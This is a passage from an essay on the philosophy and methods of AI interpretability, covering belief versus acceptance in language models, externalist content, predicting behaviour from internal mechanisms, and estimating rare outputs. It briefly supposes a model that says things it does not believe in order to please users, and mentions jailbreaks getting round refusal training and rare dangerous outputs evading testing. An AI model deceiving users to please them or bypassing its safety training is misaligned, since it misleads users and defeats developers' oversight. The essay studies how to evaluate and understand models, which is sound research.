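*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers rely too much on looking inside AI systems. They usually list what a belief has to do, then look for an internal state that does it. Herrmann and Levinstein's list, for example, requires beliefs to be mostly true, fit together, work the same way across topics and guide what the system does. The paper also argues that researchers using probes can easily find what they expect. A direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones might actually track whether experts widely believe them. Some early truth probes,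 trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones.

Their main objection is that probes can't separate belief from acceptance. To accept a claim, in Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial. Acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief should change with the evidence, so to tell them apart we have to see what someone does when only the stakes change. For instance, we could tell our model, in French, that a student will fail an exam if the model gets Australia's capital wrong. If it then says Canberra, it probably never believed that the capital was Sydney.

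Friedman and Duede therefore recommend studying behaviour across many realistic settings, and using tools that examine a model's internals as support. This is good advice for learning about a model, and we would have been misled about ours if we had tested it in only one language. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits how much behaviour can establish, since even a complete record of it would fit opposite goals. We also cannot determine from the behaviour or the weights which settings to compare, or which differences in behaviour distinguish belief from acceptance.

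### Whether models act steadily enough

Even if a model represents the world, it may not have desires. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence for representations in language models but leave open whether the models have robust enough dispositions to act. Interpretationists require such dispositions because they ascribe goals to explain actions. Representationalists generally require them too, because an internal state that never guides a system's behaviour can hardly be a belief.

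Coding agents are perhaps the best evidence that models act. They divide a large job into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these agents' goals and that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. They also cite Millière's argument that current training produces only shallow tendencies, which depend heavily on the prompt.

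Users set the goals, but this doesn't seem very important, since employees often adopt goals that a manager gives them. Engineers can also give an agent a memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a file of observations and plans that a language model reads and adds to. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and used their suggestions in its plans. In such a system, the best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the file. If we gave the same weights a different file, the character would believe something else, so whatever has the belief must include the file.

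Goldstein and Levinstein consider unstable behaviour potentially the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model act very differently, the model is hard to see as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies that philosophers could develop. One is that each conversation produces a different agent, so an agent playing chess today need not share the interests of one that wrote poetry yesterday. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

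On the first reply, there would be an English-speaking agent that believes the capital is Canberra and a French-speaking one that believes it is Sydney. That works if each conversation keeps to one language. But if a user switches from English to French halfway through, we would have to say either that one agent has replaced another or that the agent has changed its mind without any new evidence.

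The second reply is easy to make fit, because almost any behaviour looks rational given a suitable hidden goal. It is credible only if it predicts something we didn't use to construct it. If our model answers "Sydney" to please French speakers who expect that answer, it should answer "Canberra" to a French speaker who has just mentioned that Sydney isn't the capital. We might also find that its activations represent Canberra just before it answers "Sydney". If neither prediction succeeds, it would be better to suppose that the model is simply confused in French.

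### Content that depends on the outside world

On all these accounts, a model's weights and inputs could fix its beliefs if we settled the right principles of interpretation. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) deny that the weights and inputs are enough. They are externalists, who hold that what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system, such as its environment, its history and the community whose words it uses. Suppose that two people have identical brains, but one grew up surrounded by water and the other by a different clear liquid. Externalists would say that the first has beliefs about water and the second about the other liquid.

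They compare searching for content inside a network to searching for what makes a coin valuable. Nobody would find the coin's value by examining its atoms, its molecules or the ridges on its edge, because the value depends on how people use coins.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applicants. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Cappelen and Dever suggest, as a first approximation, that its outputs are about credit risk because the training rewarded it for matching the assessors' judgements of risk. They adapt this from Kripke's theory of names. On that theory, someone can use "Feynman" to talk about Feynman because a chain of speakers leads back to him, even if they couldn't describe him well enough to pick him out.

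Another company could train a network to predict how much people like French films and, by coincidence, end up with exactly the same weights. Both networks would give an applicant called Lucie a score of 550. On Cappelen and Dever's view, the original network's score would be about her credit and the new network's score would be about her taste in films. So the weights alone don't determine what a score is about.

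What each company trained its network to predict is a historical fact, which an interpreter could get wrong and so misread the score, so this does not yet make content relative to the interpreter. But externalists developed their theories for human beings, and to apply them to machines we have to decide which similarities matter. SmartCredit, for example, lacks the intention to use a word as its teachers did, so Cappelen and Dever need something else to play that part. They propose choosing the theory of content that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge, and they accept that AI systems with interests of their own might have reason to choose differently. So on their view content depends on facts outside the system, and the right theory of content depends partly on what we want from it.

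Chalmers agrees that some content depends on the environment, but he also believes in "narrow content", which depends only on a system's internal state. We could ascribe a belief about "the clear liquid around here", which both people in the example share, instead of one about water. Alternatively, a thought logger could take facts about the environment as part of its input. A bank needs the content that depends on the environment, because it has to know whether 550 is a measure of risk or of taste in films. An engineer who only wants to predict the next applicant's score doesn't need to know which company trained the network, because the same weights will give the same number.

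## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from internal structure

An engineer can find SmartCredit's score for a new applicant by running the network, without a theory of how it works. A description of the network's structure becomes more useful when she can't try every case that matters, or can't tell from a score whether it is good. If the description also predicts the network's behaviour correctly in cases that weren't used to find it, that seems to be a reason to think it isn't just one of the many mappings that fit the original data.

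### An argument from prediction

Geiger and colleagues think that questions about implementation are best explored together with generalisation and prediction. We can turn this suggestion into an argument. Suppose that researchers use one set of inputs to find a description of a network's structure, and then test it on others:

1. The description predicts the network's behaviour on the new inputs much better than chance.
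2. Nobody used the new inputs to choose or adjust the description.
3. The weights already fixed how the network would respond to the new inputs.
4. If the description had fitted the original inputs only because of the interpreter's choices, its success on the new ones would be an unlikely coincidence.
5. So the description probably captures something about the network that the interpreter did not supply.

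This argument does not support the codebook for the XOR network, because the codebook's author looked up the network's answer before writing each entry. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible map for sentences about Juana and Kristi fails the test, because it worked badly when they changed the names.

Researchers can easily violate the second premise without noticing. If they try twenty descriptions on the new inputs and report the best one, they have used those inputs to choose it. The fourth premise requires the new inputs to differ from the old ones in some way that matters, because a description that only summarises the network's past answers may do well on near copies of the same questions.

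A critic could object that accurate predictions show a description is useful, not that it is true. A falling barometer predicts storms but doesn't cause them, and someone might predict a chatbot's mistakes from the length of the prompt without knowing anything about the chatbot's algorithm. Descriptions that disagree can also make the same predictions. If we reverse both the planner and the signs of the rewards in our description of an agent, we predict the same actions.

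The argument's conclusion is only that a successful description captures something about the network, not that the description is part of the mechanism. The barometer example supports the same kind of conclusion, because a barometer does track air pressure. Successful prediction is therefore evidence that a description isn't arbitrary, but it gives no reason to prefer one description over another that makes the same predictions.

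### Two ways to check brackets

Suppose we train two networks to accept strings of properly matched brackets, such as "(())", and reject all others. The counting network adds 1 for each opening bracket, subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, and accepts the string if the final total is 0. The nesting network keeps the same total but also records whether it ever fell below 0, which happens when a bracket closes before it has opened. It accepts the string only if the total never fell below 0 and ended at 0.

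| String | Final total | Ever below 0? | Counting network | Nesting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | No | Accept | Accept |
| (()) | 0 | No | Accept | Accept |
| (() | 1 | No | Reject | Reject |
|) | −1 | Yes | Reject | Reject |
| )( | 0 | Yes | Accept | Reject |

If the first four strings are the training data, both networks get all four right, but only the nesting network gets the fifth right.

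If we know where each network stores its total, we can tell the networks apart without testing them on the fifth string. We run each network on "())" and replace the final total, −1, with the 0 that it has on "()". The counting network now accepts the string, but the nesting network still rejects it because its record that the total fell below 0 is unchanged. From this experiment on two training strings, we can predict that the counting network will wrongly accept ")(" and that the nesting network will reject it. A network that treated ")(" as a special case, as a rule like "grue" would, could still prove us wrong, but the experiment supports the prediction much better than the training scores alone could.

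Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that the same thing can happen in large models. Training data usually leave the solution underspecified, meaning that many settings of the weights perform equally well on them, but some of these settings solve the problem in different ways and so behave differently on new inputs. Developers mostly try to make a model safe by choosing its training data, which shape its internal structure only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that good test results are not enough to assure us that a widely used model is safe.

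They are right that two networks with the same architecture must have different weights if they treat the input ")(" differently. But some differences, such as the order of the hidden units, don't affect behaviour, so researchers have to find out which ones do. An evaluator who thinks of ")(" can simply test it, so examining a network's internals helps most with inputs nobody has thought of.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also explain why learning might favour the wrong solution. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Let u be a simple solution and v a more complex but more accurate one. If we learn from n examples by Bayesian inference, then, leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds of u against v is

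(λᵥ − λᵤ) log n − (lossᵤ − lossᵥ) n

where λ measures a solution's complexity and the loss is its average error per example. Suppose that a few strings like ")(" do appear in training, so that counting has a loss 0.01 higher than nesting, and that its λ is lower by 20. The formula favours counting until n reaches about 19,800, and nesting after that. If no such strings appear, the losses are equal and the simpler rule stays ahead however much data we add. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, and it need not find the solution that the formula favours. The calculation does show that a developer could include the right examples and still get the wrong rule.

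### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether a language model's internal structure can be used to predict if its answers are correct. They chose to predict correctness because anyone with the weights can run the model to see its answer, but the output doesn't show whether that answer is correct.

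They used five tasks. In one, the model had to complete sentences like the example about Juana and Kristi. In another, PriceTag, it had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. RAVEL tests factual knowledge, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and UnlearnHP tests whether a model follows instructions. Researchers already had a good account of how models do the first two tasks, but only a partial account of how they do the other three.

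Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works roughly as follows for the sentences about names:

1. Using ordinary sentences, find the part of the activations that stores whether the right answer is the first or the second name. (Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, with linear maps.)
2. Run the model on a new sentence and record the value of that part.
3. Insert this value into the model's runs on several ordinary sentences that it answered correctly.
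4. If the model then tends to pick the name in the position that the algorithm predicts, expect its answer to the new sentence to be correct.

They compared this with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. The other is a probe trained to separate correct from incorrect answers using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Half the answers in each test set were correct, and they again measured performance by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

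On ordinary sentences about names, counterfactual simulation scored 0.999, confidence 0.935 and the probe 0.822. But counterfactual simulation had no general advantage on familiar inputs. The probe scored higher on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907), and confidence scored slightly higher on MMLU.

Huang and colleagues then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve the task but did make the model less accurate. The table gives one change for each task and, where they tried several versions of a method, that method's best result.

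| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

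Counterfactual simulation ranked first for eight of the ten changes tested. Rephrasing the sentences about names lowered the probe's score from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. The probe had presumably learned to recognise a feature of the original wording that happened to accompany correct answers.

These results fit the argument from prediction well. Huang and colleagues located the variables using ordinary inputs, and the variables remained informative on altered ones. But the advantage was large only where they knew the algorithm well or the task had a clear structure. For UnlearnHP, it was smaller than the variation between runs. They also chose how to alter the inputs and always kept the task the same.

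A variable's causal role didn't guarantee good predictions either. Value probing, another of their methods, measures how clearly a causal variable takes one of its usual values, and it scored only 0.611 on names from another language. Some representations in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidate locations for a variable have similar interchange intervention accuracy, we should prefer the one that better predicts the model's correctness. This gives researchers a reason to choose between some mappings that are equally good under causal abstraction alone. They searched only with linear maps, so they haven't shown that an elaborate non-linear map would predict worse.

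### Which evidence supports which claim

The probe that failed on rephrased sentences was accurate on the sentences used to train it, but it would be a mistake to conclude too much from that accuracy. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's "causal ladder" to match kinds of evidence to kinds of claim. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals about a single case, and evidence from one rung doesn't establish claims on a higher one.

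The main example is refusal. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may not compute refusal, though, because an earlier layer could be influencing both the activations and the reply. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, then the change affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that we have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

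On the top rung, we take one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that run, and we need a model of the underlying structure to extend it to others. Joshi and colleagues regard most such counterfactual claims as unverifiable without special data. That seems too pessimistic about exact changes to the activations, since we can rerun the prompt with the change in place. But their worry is fair for a claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because we would first have to decide which change in the activations counts as recognising this.

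Even evidence of the right kind may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. What we can identify therefore depends on how we can interact with a system. Similarly, we can't distinguish the two bracket networks by their answers to the training strings, but we can by replacing the stored total.

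Joshi and colleagues also cite cases in which success in one setting did not carry over to another. Tan and colleagues found that steering along a direction can fail to change behaviour reliably even when a probe for that direction is accurate. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit that seems to explain a behaviour on the test set can be brittle on other inputs. Huang and colleagues had to test their claim about names from another language separately, because their interventions on ordinary sentences were not enough to justify it. An evaluator who relies on their method for another kind of input is assuming that the mechanism works the same way there.

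### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Counterfactual simulation needs an input, so it can't warn a developer about a dangerous reply to a prompt no one has tried. She might instead ask how likely such a reply is. A reply that occurs once in a hundred million inputs will probably never appear in testing, but would appear about ten times in a billion requests. The weights fix this probability once someone has specified how likely each input is.

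Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, would rank a particular token highest on random inputs of a given kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. In that many runs on random inputs, a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million has less than a 1% chance of ranking highest even once.

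One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search. If the method draws an input a thousand times more often than it would normally occur, it counts that input as a thousandth of a case. The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any such input. Its main version splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines parts from different runs. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are extreme, each part is extreme once in 10,000 runs, and the two are independent. The true probability is then 1 in 100 million. In 65,536 runs, each part will be extreme about 6.6 times, probably never together. But those runs give about 4.3 billion possible pairs, and both parts are extreme in about 43 of them, which matches the true probability.

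Importance sampling did best, and extrapolation also did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because it might work when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and inputs again in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, because the recombined parts aren't independent.

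Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It estimates how often the activations come fairly close to producing the token, then how often those come closer still, and multiplies the results. For example, eight stages with a chance of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 100 million. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Which method is best therefore depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The new method also assumes a particular distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to that assumption.

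### Estimating without running the network

These methods all start by running the model on samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, instead estimate the expected output directly from the weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network. The algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the network and never runs the network on any particular input, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

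For example, suppose a single unit computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and outputs ReLU(z), where the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z also follows a bell curve, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. We can calculate that the average of ReLU(z) is 5/√(2π), or about 2, and that z exceeds 25 about once in 3.5 million inputs. Finding the second result by sampling would take millions of runs. In later layers the distributions are no longer exact bell curves. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, which include the means and covariances of the activations and, at higher orders, measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

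In tests on networks with four hidden layers, 256 units per layer and random weights, the best versions of the algorithm had a squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling achieved with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

For rare events, the algorithm was given about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. When the true probability was a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695, the algorithm's typical error (the root mean square) was less than 30% of that probability. At the same probability, sampling has a typical error of ten times the true value, because it nearly always gives an estimate of zero and a single hit gives an estimate a hundred times too high. The algorithm outperformed every method it was compared with until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than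 1 in 5,695.

None of this yet applies to a chatbot, whose weights come from training. Wu and colleagues rely on random weights for their guarantees, and they expect that an algorithm for trained networks would also need information about how training selected the weights.

### What the weights fix and what anyone can find out

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as an algorithm that calculates an estimate from a structural explanation of a network, whether or not a person could understand the explanation. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, the group conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold and add that the algorithm may need the network's training history. The conjecture implies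 that we could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play.

Success on trained networks seems a long way off. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. For most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 weights, the researchers say it would be a major breakthrough to estimate overall behaviour from structure as accurately as they can by sampling random inputs. They can't yet do this for the 432-weight network, even though they know every weight and can calculate the output on any input.

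Some behaviour that a model's weights fix may be computationally infeasible for anyone to discover, so being unable to predict what a model would do doesn't show that its structure leaves the matter open. For example, an evaluator may not know whether any prompt of a certain length would make a model print a working password. The answer is a fact about the model, and a faster computer or a better algorithm might reveal it. But whether a true but misleading answer counts as dishonest depends on how the evaluator defines "dishonest", so more computation won't settle it.
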